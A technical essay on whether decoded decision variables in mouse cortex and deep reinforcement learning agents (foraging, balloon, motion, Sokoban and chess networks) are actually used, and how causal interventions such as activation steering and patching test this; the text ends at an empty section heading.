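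A mouse using a simpler, stimulus-bound strategy tracks failures minus rewards at the site, called the "negative value". After one reward followed by three failures, the number of consecutive failures is 3 and the negative value is 2. After five rewards followed by three failures, the number of consecutive failures is still 3, but the negative value is −2. A mouse that infers would be equally ready to leave in both cases, while a stimulus-bound mouse would stay longer after the five rewards.

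In 23 of 42 sessions from 21 mice, the number of earlier rewards had little effect on how many failures the mouse tolerated. In the other 19, mice tolerated more failures after more rewards. Four mice switched strategy from one session to the next. The two variables together predicted the moment of leaving moderately well, with a median deviance explained of 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a simulated mouse that used consecutive failures, the figure was only 0.25, because leaving is partly random even when the strategy is known.

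### The variable that the mouse was not using

In 11 of their recording sessions, Cazettes and colleagues fitted decoders to neurons in the secondary motor cortex (M2), an area that helps to time self-initiated actions. As they expected, they could decode the variable that the mouse was using, but in every session they could also decode the one it was not using. In one session, consecutive failures explained 0.164 of the variance in leaving and negative value only 0.004, yet both could be decoded from M2. Across sessions, how well a variable could be decoded had no relation to how well it predicted behaviour (P = 0.9).

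The two variables had an average correlation of 0.79, so a decoder for one might succeed by picking up the other. The team tested this by selecting stretches of licks in which the variables were almost uncorrelated and, separately, by decoding the part of each variable that the other could not account for. Both variables remained decodable in both tests.

Mice might also have switched strategies within a session, using each variable for part of it. The team fitted a model that divides a session into periods with different strategies, and found at least one switch in 8 of the 11 sessions. But decoding a variable was no easier in the periods when the mouse relied on it.

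M2 also carried the total number of outcomes and the number of consecutive rewards, but not every signal with a similar time course. When the team silenced M2 with light, the variables predicted less accurately when the animal would leave, so the area contributes to the decision. However, decoding from M2 does not identify which variable the choice was based on.

The result differed in the orbitofrontal cortex, another part of the frontal lobe. The part of consecutive failures that negative value could not explain was decodable there, but the part of negative value that consecutive failures could not explain was not. This fits with *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, which introduced the task and found that inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex made mice revert from the inference-based strategy to the stimulus-bound one.

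Other work suggests that M2's mixture may not be typical. *Flexible foraging decisions by configuration of orthogonal integrator dynamics* reports foraging variables in largely separate groups of neurons, whereas Cazettes and colleagues found heavily overlapping groups. *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions* (Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in mice accumulating sensory evidence, frontal regions encoded the choice more strongly when the mice followed the stimulus than when they fell back on a preferred side. But this study decoded the choice itself, which can be easier to read in one strategy even if the variables behind every strategy are always present.

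A mouse that sometimes changes strategy could benefit from keeping a spare variable ready. A trained agent with frozen weights has no such need, but its recurrent layer may still hold a variable it doesn't use to decide. A probe that reads a running total from the motion agent's LSTM layer would show that the total is available, but the actor might still ignore it and wait for a strong sample.

### Foraging agents

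Before the motion study, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained twelve agents on another decision about when to leave, in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*. Each agent moved around a simulated flat world with two patches. A patch gave a reward of (1/30) × e^(−0.01n) on the nth step inside it, and entering one patch refilled the other. According to the marginal value theorem, the best rule is to leave when the reward rate in the patch drops below the average rate for the whole environment, including travel.

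The agents left after 122 steps on average, when the reward had fallen to about 30% of its starting value. They stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra metre between the patches, consistent with the theorem and with animal behaviour. On average, they stayed 15.8 steps longer than the theorem's optimum. Discounting explains at least part of this, since it makes the refilled patch at the end of a journey worth less, and agents trained with less discounting came closer to the optimum.

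Wispinski and colleagues report that the agents' internal dynamics resemble recordings from single neurons in foraging monkeys. Each patch darkened from white to black as it ran down, so the agents could see the current reward. A unit whose activity climbs during a visit could therefore track either the number of steps or the colour. The resemblance alone doesn't show that the agents use an accumulator, although a simple one can in theory approximate the marginal value theorem.

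Ordinary trials cannot separate these possibilities, because the reward formula links the number of steps, the current reward, the colour and the total reward collected since the patch was last full, so that any one of them determines the others. An investigator would have to break this link, for instance by freezing the colour while the reward keeps falling, and see whether the agent still leaves on time.

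### Balloon agents and human neurons

In the balloon task, a player inflates a balloon and can bank more points the larger it gets, but earns nothing if it pops. Price, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analogous neural representations underlying risky decision making in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents on blocks of 50 balloons. The balloons within a block popped at similar sizes, and the agent had to learn roughly what size that was. Its network had a recurrent layer of 64 units and received the balloon's current size, the previous action and the previous reward.

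The team sorted the recurrent units into types by their activity over time, rather than fitting a probe to choices, and then sorted the agents by their mix of types. About 55% of agents were "bimodal", which inflated the balloon either briefly or for a long time, depending on the block. Another 15% were "explorers", which inflated it a little further as the block went on. The bimodal agents scored higher. The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most. In bimodal agents, activity along the first component separated the blocks into two groups, while in explorers it changed more evenly with balloon size.

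Price, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices*, repeated the work with 400 agents and used a regression to find a "balloon size axis" in their activity. The angle between this axis and the first principal component averaged 28 degrees in bimodal agents and 69 degrees in explorers, so balloon size dominated activity much more in the bimodal agents.

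However, balloon size is one of the network's inputs, so finding it in the activity is unsurprising. An agent that inflates briefly in some blocks and for a long time in others also encounters different ranges of sizes, and its average activity might split into two groups for that reason alone. It would be more informative to compare activity at the same size, say 0.3, in a block where balloons pop near 0.4 and in one where they pop near 0.9. Any difference would have to come from the agent's memory of earlier balloons.

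In *Strategies and Representations Developed by Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Liu, Smith and Borisyuk (2025) looked at units with that kind of memory. Cautious explorers had more units that responded to the outcomes of recent balloons. Another type of agent had few units that encoded past inflation times, and the team suspects that its exploration depends on pops. If so, agents trained on the same task can use different variables, and a result from one representative agent may not hold for the rest.

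To compare the agents with people, the 2026 study recorded 597 neurons from epilepsy patients who played a version with three balloon colours, each with its own range of popping sizes. It pooled neurons from patients with the same strategy, 473 from bimodal players and 124 from explorers. In the bimodal group, activity followed separate arcs for the three colours, in order of size, much as in the bimodal agents. The explorers' neural activity showed no such order and did not resemble that of the explorer agents.

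Some of the numbers give weaker support than the plots. Only 4.2% of neurons in the bimodal group and 5.6% in the explorer group distinguished the balloon categories individually, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. In people, the angle between the size axis and the first principal component was 114.0 degrees for bimodal players and 64.8 for explorers, which Price and colleagues describe as analogous to the angles in the agents. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so 114.0 degrees is equivalent to 66.0, and the two human groups hardly differ on this measure.

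A network can resemble a brain region in ways unrelated to behaviour. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Reveal Neural Representations of Exploration* (Scherf, 2026) compared a deep reinforcement learning model with brain scans of people choosing among three options. The model's internal states matched the structure of activity in several regions, but that structure varied with how much people explored only in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

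### Testing one variable against another

The mouse study suggests a procedure for agents. The investigator writes down each rival variable as a formula, finds trials where the formulas disagree, and checks which one predicts the agent's choices.

Trials where the candidate variables favour different answers matter because the variables usually favour the same one. Suppose that a running total and the strongest sample so far favour the same side on 90% of trials, and that the agent always follows the total. The strongest sample will still predict 90% of the agent's answers, although the agent doesn't use it, and will be wrong on the other 10%. A score over all trials understates this difference, and a modest amount of noise could hide it completely.

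For the motion agent, the candidate variables would include a perfect total, a leaky total, the latest sample and the strongest sample so far. The investigator can compute all of them from the agent's own 64 filter outputs, which avoids assuming that the agent detects motion as the hand-built detector does. The investigator can also easily find cases where the candidates imply different choices, by generating thousands of dot displays and keeping those in which, for example, many weak rightward samples surround one strong leftward sample.

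A regression could also use the latest sample, the total of all earlier samples and the time elapsed to predict at each step whether the agent will now answer "right". If the agent uses extrema detection, the earlier total should not improve the prediction once the latest sample is known. If it accumulates evidence without loss, a unit of earlier evidence should count as much as a unit of new evidence. If the accumulation is leaky, earlier evidence should still count, but less than new evidence. Running the same regression on the agents without a recurrent layer would check the method. These agents have no access to earlier samples, so the regression must be at fault if it gives the earlier total a clear weight.

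The investigator can then repeat the test with variables decoded from the LSTM layer. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* reports that a compressed version of the monkeys' prefrontal activity predicted their next choices better than the true task variables did. Similarly, if the agent keeps a slightly inaccurate total and acts on it, the decoded total should predict its mistakes better than the true total does. If a decoded variable closely matches the true one but does not help to predict the answers, the agent probably does not use it, like the second variable in M2. Even a decoded variable that predicts every answer might only correlate with the one the actor uses, and the investigator would have to intervene on the activity itself to rule that out.

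## Does the agent act on what the probe reads?

The agent would choose the same actions if nobody had fitted a probe, because the probe is not part of it. In a causal intervention, an investigator deliberately changes a network's activity and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted.

### How information can be readable and unused

In a hypothetical network, unit 1 encodes the preference for right over left, and unit 2 carries an exact copy of that signal. The actor's score for right minus its score for left is 2 × r₁, where r₁ is the activity of unit 1, so unit 2 has no influence on the choice. Because the two units have identical activity, a probe fitted to past choices with a penalty on large weights gives each a weight of 1. The decision variable (DV) it decodes then equals the actor's score difference on every trial. But adding 1 to unit 2's activity raises the decoded DV by 1 without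 changing the agent's behaviour.

The next layer multiplies the hidden state h by a weight matrix W. Any change v in the null space of W, meaning Wv = 0, does not affect that layer's output, because W(h + v) = Wh. Even without an exact null space, large changes to the hidden state can barely affect the actor in many directions. Activity in those directions may serve the critic instead, or have no function.

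A probe can also put weight on a unit that carries no preference. Suppose unit 1 carries the preference plus a random fluctuation, and unit 2 carries only the same fluctuation. The best probe gives them weights of 1 and −1, because subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the fluctuation. Yet the average states before "right" and "left" answers differ only in unit 1. If an investigator pushes the network towards "right" along the probe's weights, unit 2 falls, which never happens when the network comes to favour right on its own. The probe's weights and the difference between the average states are therefore both worth trying as directions for a push.

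### Adding, removing and swapping

The two-unit probe from the first section has b₀ = 0.2, b₁ = 1.5 and b₂ = −0.8. Its inputs are unit activities, rescaled so that every unit has the same spread. Early in the trial the activities were −0.6 and 0.4, so the DV was −1.02.

The most common intervention adds a multiple α of the probe's weights to the activity. This raises the DV by α(1.5² + 0.8²), or 2.89α. With α = 0.706, the activities become 0.46 and −0.16, and the DV becomes +1.02. To apply this to the real network, the investigator multiplies the change to each unit by that unit's original spread. If the agent acts on this DV, it should now answer "right" more often and sooner.

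Removing the direction means subtracting the component of the activity that lies along it. Later in the trial the activities were 1.0 and −0.5. Subtracting 0.657 times the probe's weights leaves about 0.01 and 0.03, and the DV falls to the constant, 0.2. Removing the direction would bring the DV to 0.2 from any starting point. An agent that keeps its running total in this direction should lose the total and have to start again. If the investigator removes the direction at every step, that agent should do no better than one that sees only the latest frames. If accuracy does not drop, the agent does not need this direction, although it may hold the same information elsewhere.

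Swapping, which machine learning researchers call activation patching, replaces part of the activity in one trial with activity from another. The investigator takes the component along the probe's direction from a trial heading for "right" and puts it into a trial heading for "left", leaving the other components alone. If the agent acts on what the probe reads, its answer should move towards "right". Swapping the LSTM layer's whole state would be much less informative, because it would carry over everything the agent remembers and so wouldn't show which part affected the answer.

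In an LSTM, the result also depends on which activity the investigator changes. The network computes the hidden state from the cell state at each step. A single change to the hidden state affects the actor immediately and the gates at the next step, but it does not directly change the cell state, where a running total is most likely to be stored. A change to the cell state lasts as long as the forget gate allows. An agent could therefore use a running total to decide even if changing its hidden state has little effect on its behavior.

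### Controls, and states the network never enters

Pushing the network's activity along the probe's direction can change behaviour just by disrupting the network. The usual control is a push of the same size in a random direction. With 128 units, a random direction typically overlaps with the probe's direction by about 1/√128, or 0.09, so the random push moves the decoded decision variable about an eleventh as far. If random pushes change the agent's answers as often as the probe's push does, the effect has little to do with the decision variable.

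Random directions are a fairly weak control. Activity in a trained network usually varies a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. A random direction lies mostly in the rest, where changes may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control uses a direction that is perpendicular to the probe's and along which activity naturally varies about as much.

Investigators should also try pushes of different strengths. If the agent uses the DV, small pushes should have small effects in the predicted direction, and the effects should grow with the strength of the push. An effect that appears only at an extreme strength may occur because the push puts the network in a state it never enters on its own.

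Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can push a network's activity outside its natural distribution. Suppose that all natural states of two units lie within a circle of radius 1, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping one coordinate between these two states can produce (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate came from a natural state. They also found that three common kinds of intervention all moved activity away from its natural distribution, even where behaviour changed as intended.

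Some of these departures are harmless because they lie in directions that later layers ignore. Others activate pathways that are normally inactive. Such a pathway might produce exactly the behaviour the investigator predicted, and so seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. Grant and colleagues stress that how harmful a departure is depends on the claim being made. Pushing the network into an unnatural state can show that a direction can steer the agent, but not that the agent normally uses that direction.

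One way to detect such states is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the average relative to the natural spread, accounting for correlations between units. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, flags an altered state by default if this distance is above 2. That threshold would be useless for the whole LSTM layer, because if its 128 units follow a normal distribution, a typical natural state already lies about √128, or 11, from the average. A better test compares the altered states with natural ones that were left out when estimating the spread. A simpler check is whether any unit of the hidden state has been pushed beyond 1 or −1. The network cannot reach such a state, because each unit's value is a number between 0 and 1 multiplied by a tanh.

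### A recurrent agent that pushes boxes

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest use of these methods on a reinforcement learning agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. Playing well requires looking ahead because the player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable.

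The agent is model-free, meaning that it has no built-in component for predicting what its actions will do. Its network has three recurrent layers called ConvLSTMs, whose LSTM units form a grid that matches the board, with 32 cell-state values for each square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each run an internal tick. They trained the agent on 250 million moves.

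They guessed that such an agent would plan square by square, and defined two concepts to look for. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent goes on to do, so they ran the agent to the end of each level and labelled the earlier moments afterwards.

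For each square, a linear probe received only the 32 cell-state values at that position. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues instead used macro F1, which scores each of the five labels separately for missed cases and false alarms, then averages the five scores. A perfect probe scores 1. The averages below are calculated from the separate scores they list.

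| What the probe reads | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| The board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The gap is large, but a probe given only one square of the board has no information about where the walls are, while each position in the network combines information from its surroundings. An untrained network of the same design would have been a harder baseline.

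Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes trained to predict these actions from a whole layer at once did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The agent seems to store its plan as a map of arrows on the board rather than as a sequence of moves.

### Watching a plan change

Reading the probes on all 64 squares gives a picture of the routes the agent plans to take. Bush and colleagues repeated this at each tick and saw several routes grow at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and join up in between.

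The decoded plans also show the agent changing its mind, here about routes rather than between left and right. In one level, the plan first sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the way to another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced the short one. In another level, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target. Only one of the boxes could go elsewhere, and by the fifth tick the plan had sent it to a different target.

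The examples are pictures from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make plans easy to see, and they did not count how often the agent revises its plans. To measure whether plans improve, they held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 ticks before it could move. The probes' predictions of what it would later do became more accurate over those ticks in all three layers.

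The agent's behaviour agreed with this. In another set of levels, the agent starts next to a box that it can immediately push onto a target, but doing so blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. With a corridor of two squares, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. With a corridor of 14 squares, it needed three extra steps to reach that rate, as expected if the plan has to be built backwards from the far end before it can affect the first move.

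### Forcing a worse route

None of this shows that the agent follows the decoded plan. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In 200 of these levels, the agent had to walk to another part of the board, and in another 200 it had to push a box to a target.

At every step, the intervention added the probe's vector for "never" to the cell state at each square of the short route. It also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had set off along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The comparison used vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length.

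| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent had to finish the puzzle, so merely disrupting it would usually count as a failure, but random vectors still often sent it the long way. Their success rate varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five random probes in the levels where the agent chose its own route. Perhaps some random vectors kept the agent off the short route, leaving only the long one. The results without the "never" vectors fit this explanation, because success then fell much more for the agent's own routes than for the boxes' routes.

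As expected, weak vectors had little effect, and very strong ones made the intervention fail. Changing more squares along the long route helped at low strengths but hurt at high ones. Bush and colleagues suggest that strong interventions took the activity outside its usual range, but they did not measure how far.

After an intervention, the probes showed the agent planning the long route. This was almost guaranteed on the altered squares, because the added vectors were the probe's own. The change is informative only where it spread to squares that Bush and colleagues had left alone. The result is also less clear as evidence about changes of mind, because they added the vectors repeatedly. It shows that the agent follows a plan that someone keeps imposing on it, but the agent might have gone back to the short route if they had added the vectors only once.

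The most convincing test improved the agent's performance. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels, again with a tempting box at the entrance to a corridor, and the agent solved none of them without extra time. They then added a vector for either stepping into the corridor or pushing the box out of the way. At suitable layers and strengths, this let the agent solve levels it had always failed. Damaging a network rarely helps it solve harder puzzles, so this is good evidence that the vectors carry something the agent uses to plan.

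### The best layer to read is not always the best to change

In the same levels, the vector for pushing the box aside did no better than a random vector when Bush and colleagues added it to layer 2. Yet their probes read box pushes most accurately in layer 2, with a score of 0.93. The vector worked much better in layer 3, where the score was 0.87.

A larger agent, with nine recurrent layers and one tick per move, showed a similar mismatch. Probes for box pushes were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but interventions on the box's route succeeded far more often at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the plan but only layer 6 alters it.

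Bush and colleagues also trained an agent with no memory. It used a ResNet, a network made of a series of blocks, here 24, that each add a correction to their input. Probe accuracy for box pushes rose until about the tenth block, and for the agent's own movements until about the sixteenth. But interventions worked very well at the first block, where the probes were less accurate. They think the network forms an initial plan in the first block and refines it in later ones, so an early change affects all the later blocks.

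A more mundane explanation may be that the 23 blocks after the first can turn a rough change there into a coherent plan, while a change near the end has to be right already because few blocks remain to refine it. The vectors in this agent and the nine-layer one also had to be scaled up by a factor of four before they worked well, so unnatural states are a greater concern in these two agents. On either explanation, an investigator who tests only the layer with the best probe could miss the layer where the agent is easiest to steer.

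### Replacing the probe with the network's own units

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked inside another Sokoban agent of the same three-layer design without relying on probes. Each layer keeps 32 values, called channels, for every square. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that mark future routes. For instance, a high value in a "box right" channel at a given square means that a box there will go right.

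They then tried to change the agent's next action in a dataset of 10,000 moves by altering either the channels or the activity along the directions of earlier probes.

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Box movement, by probe | 82.5% |
| Box movement, by channels | 86.3% |
| Agent movement, by probe | 20.7% |
| Agent movement, by channels | 53.2% |
| Next action, by the channels nearest the output | 99.7% |

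Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan as well as to those that carry it, as in the invented two-unit network. The probe's direction does much worse than the network's own for the agent's movements, but only slightly worse for the boxes'. Both agent scores are low partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the dataset included moves on which it was. The highest score is the weakest evidence about planning, since the channels nearest the output are close to being the action itself.

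They also removed information by erasing a channel's value from the previous step and letting the network recompute it from the current board. Unlike holding the channel at zero, this left its values fairly normal while preventing it from carrying a plan forward. Doing this to the 59 route channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the route channels, which cut the share by 41.3%.

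One of their experiments examines how a network chooses between two options. They built a level where a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes were equally good. At first both routes appeared in the channels, but within about two steps the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the team cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They had located the competition between the routes and could switch it off, which no probe of the eventual choice can do.

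### Moves ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied similar questions by swapping activity in Leela, a neural network that plays chess. It used puzzles with a best first move, an opponent's reply and a third move. For each puzzle, it made a slightly altered version and copied the network's activity from that version into the original, one square at a time. Copying the layer 10 activity for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%.

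The control was demanding because it used, for each puzzle, the largest effect from any square outside those expected to matter. That effect was still much smaller, so the swap shows that the first move depends on activity at a square the game will reach only two moves later.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extended the search in 2025 and found signs of the fifth and seventh moves with both probes and swaps. However, probe accuracy for the seventh move was low, and the network seemed to be near its limit. The effects varied in strength with the pattern of squares in the puzzle, and in some sets of puzzles no swap in the network's attention heads (the parts that move information between squares) had a strong effect.

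A network can also work something out and then not act on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to see whether look-ahead fails on them or runs normally and is overridden. It repeated the swaps on these puzzles and checked whether they lowered the small probability the correct move still had, which would mean look-ahead was still contributing. The paper concludes, in its subtitle, that learned priors override the look-ahead. A probe for the future moves could score well on such puzzles even though the network plays a different move.

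### Silencing a brain area

Neuroscientists met the same problem in the motion task. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from monkeys' LIP and MT, then temporarily silenced each area with a drug. LIP activity looked like evidence accumulation, and its fluctuations correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices. But silencing LIP had no measurable effect on those choices, while silencing MT, whose activity correlated less strongly with choice, badly impaired them.

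The finding challenged the standard account of LIP, but Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) offered a way to reconcile the two in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as the earlier study had, on one side of the brain in four monkeys, two of which judged moving dots. In the first hundred trials, all four became less likely to choose the target on the opposite side. The bias then faded and had almost gone by trial 500, although the area was still silent. In three monkeys it also became weaker from one session to the next. Other parts of the brain had presumably taken over.

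Averaging over a long session could easily miss such an effect. Jeurissen and colleagues concluded that a failure to disrupt behaviour does not rule out a causal role; an area can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it.

An agent with frozen weights cannot learn to compensate for silenced units over 500 trials, which makes a null result easier to interpret. But it may have redundant copies of the information from the start. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, set groups of units to zero in agents that balance or swing up a pole. In one task, silencing up to half of the first layer generally did no harm, and in others some deletions improved the score. Silencing also tests whether an agent needs certain units, not whether a particular preference in their activity guides its choice.

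An intervention can also affect a decision without changing which option is chosen. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that when researchers silenced part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements, the threshold for one of the two answers rose by 31.9% in a model fitted to the monkeys' choices and response times. Researchers who intervene on an agent should therefore measure when it answers as well as what it answers.

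### When the choice direction is the wrong place to push

Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) raise a more troubling possibility for the decoded DV in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*. They trained a recurrent network to reproduce the activity of 7,884 neurons from a motor area of the mouse cortex. The mice heard a tone, waited 1.2 seconds and licked left or right depending on the tone's pitch.

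The team defined three "coding" directions in the activity, one each for the tone, the choice and the response. Their main model added seven "residual" directions, along which left and right trials hardly differed. They then shifted the model's activity along each direction during the delay.

Pushing the activity along the choice direction mostly failed to flip the choice. The activity moved towards the other choice and then drifted back. Pushes along a few of the residual directions flipped the choice reliably, although each accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variation in activity. The choice direction became sensitive to pushes only late in the delay.

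A toy version shows how this can happen. Let x be the activity along the choice direction and y the activity along a residual one, with these rules for each step:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 2 y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t)

Adding 1 to x gives a value that decays to 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Adding 1 to y makes x rise from 0 to 2, stay at 2 for another step and then fall to 1.5. Adding to y therefore moves x, the choice direction, twice as far as adding to x directly. If the network also commits to a choice whenever x passes 1.5, only the addition to y changes the outcome. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues call this transient amplification.

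The team also pushed the model's activity in random directions outside the ten, which had no effect. That control was easy to pass, because the model's connections transmit only activity within the ten directions. The results describe a network fitted to average activity on correct trials, not the mouse's cortex itself. The team notes, however, that the results agree with experiments that used light to stimulate small groups of neurons.

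The finding matters for the motion agent because Wispinski and colleagues fitted their probe at the moment of the answer. Such a probe finds the direction in the agent's activity that separates left from right at that moment. Early in a trial, the activity that will decide the answer may lie along other directions, so the decoded DV could track the decision well even if changing it would have little effect on the agent's choice.

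### The experiment on the motion agent

Wispinski and colleagues did not shift their agents' activity along the decoded decision variable. In a thesis, Wispinski stimulated single units, which is a different test, and the Sokoban and chess studies concern other kinds of decision. It appears that no one has yet run this experiment on an agent that judges motion, though it would need no new training.

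The investigator would fit the probe twice, once to the hidden state and once to the cell state, and keep other trials for the test. As a useful first step, the investigator can use the known weights, without running any trials, to calculate the direction in which a small change to the hidden state most increases the policy's log odds of choosing right over left. If the probe's direction is nearly perpendicular to this one, the actor is very unlikely to be using the decoded DV directly, though the DV could still influence later steps through the recurrent connections.

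For the main test, the investigator saves the agent's complete state partway through a trial at 0% coherence and makes several copies. One copy continues undisturbed. The others receive a single push to the right or left along the probe's direction, in the cell state, and all of them see the same remaining frames. Since the agent has no internal noise, any difference between the copies comes from the push. The sizes might range from a quarter of the DV's natural spread at that step to twice that spread. Further copies receive equal pushes in random directions and in directions where activity varies as much as it does along the probe's. The different accounts of the agent predict different results:

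| How the agent decides | Decoded DV after one push to the right | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| By a running total that the probe reads | Stays higher, or fades as old evidence does | "Right" more often and sooner |
| By a running total of which the probe reads an unused copy | May stay higher | Unchanged |
| By one strong sample | Soon returns to its old course | Unchanged, unless the push itself triggers an answer |
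| Through other directions, as in the cortical model | Soon returns to its old course | Mostly unchanged after early pushes, more sensitive near the answer |

An early push might not separate the last two, but pushes along other directions would. In the cortical model, some of these pushes flip the choice many steps later, which should not happen in an agent that carries no information forward.

Extra dots provide a natural comparison, like the motion pulses that Peixoto and colleagues gave their monkeys. Suppose that a short burst of rightward motion raises the agent's decoded DV by 3 and changes 12% of its answers from "left" to "right". If the DV captures everything relevant that the burst changed, directly raising the DV by 3 should also change about 12%. If it changes only 4%, most of the burst's influence probably runs through activity that the probe misses. The investigator can also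 show the burst and subtract its effect on the DV, which should eliminate the extra "right" answers.

A last variant tests changes of mind, using the continuations with 0% coherence dots described earlier. Suppose again that 80% of continuations end in "left" when started just before a crossing, and 80% end in "right" when started just after it. The investigator takes the later state and resets only its decoded DV to the earlier value. If most continuations then end in "left", the DV's crossing caused the change of mind. If 80% still end in "right", the change happened elsewhere in the agent's activity and the DV only reflected it.

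## Where do methods made for brain recordings fail in networks?

Resetting an agent's DV to an earlier value makes sense only if a given value means the same thing at every step. This is roughly true in monkeys, where Peixoto and colleagues found much the same relation between DV and choice in short and long trials. It need not hold in an agent. Neuroscientists developed the method for sparse recordings of noisy neurons, whereas a trained network is not noisy and is easy to record.

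Wispinski and colleagues' general reply to complaints of this kind is that they compare agents with primates at the level of the algorithm, the steps that turn motion into an answer. They set aside the implementation, the neurons or LSTM units that carry out those steps, so they do not ask whether the agents match properties of the brain such as the variability of spike counts. This is a reasonable reply to some of the differences below, but it does not address differences in the measurement itself.

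### A decision variable that has lost its units

In a monkey, similar activity sometimes leads to one answer and sometimes to the other, so the probe's weights settle at a size where its predicted odds fit the observed choices. But if a flat boundary perfectly separates the agent's answers, the weights keep growing unless the fit penalizes large weights.

An invented probe with one unit shows how much this matters. Suppose the unit's activity is +1 before every "right" and −1 before every "left". With n answers and a penalty of strength λ, the regression chooses the weight w that minimises

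n log(1 + e^−w) + λw²/2

The minimum lies where n/(1 + e^w) = λw, and the resulting weight is also the DV at every "right" answer.

| Answers, n | Penalty, λ | DV at a "right" answer | Odds that the DV implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.2 | 190 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.3 | 10,800 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 7.2 | 1,400 to 1 |

The unit predicts every answer correctly in all four rows. The rows differ only in the penalty and the number of trials, so the size of the decision variable reflects the investigator's settings rather than how firm the agent's decision is.

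Peixoto and colleagues also penalised large weights, using LASSO, which sets the weights of uninformative channels to exactly zero. A penalty can distort the DV's scale in monkey recordings too, but the team checked the scale against the monkeys' choices. Their boundaries ran from 0.5 to 5, or odds of 1.6:1 to 148:1, so a few thousand trials contain enough wrong predictions for this check. For a change of mind that ends in "left", the agent's rule requires an earlier DV of 12.2. If that were log odds, the odds in favour of "right" would be about 199,000:1, and an experimenter would need about two million trials at that value to see ten wrong predictions.

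The agent's DV cannot be log odds in the middle of a trial. For a trial that ends in "right" to count as a change, the DV must first fall below −7.8, which as log odds would mean about 2,400 to 1 for "left". The team ran fewer than 10,000 test trials with this agent. Even if the DV had reached −7.8 on every trial, only about four should have ended in "right", and changes in the other direction should almost never have occurred. Yet the team's chi-squared of 43.28 implies at least 44 changes, because a test of two counts against an even split cannot give a value larger than the total count. The changes were therefore at least ten times as frequent as those odds allow.

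The reply about algorithms does not apply here, because the units come from the analysis, not the agent. Only the order of the values remains meaningful, so a DV of 12 may still indicate a stronger lean to the right than a DV of 6 at the same step.

A second regression could convert the DV back to log odds. On held-out trials, the investigator fits the agent's eventual answer to a + b × DV, with separate values of a and b for each time since the dots appeared. If 90% of trials with a DV of 12.2 at some step end in "right", the corrected value is log 9, or 2.2. The constant a also removes the probe's offset at that step. An experimenter could then define a change of mind, in monkeys and agents alike, as a swing from 80% confidence in one answer to 80% in the other (from −1.4 to +1.4). The correction cannot help if the probe's direction is wrong.

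### Changes with different causes

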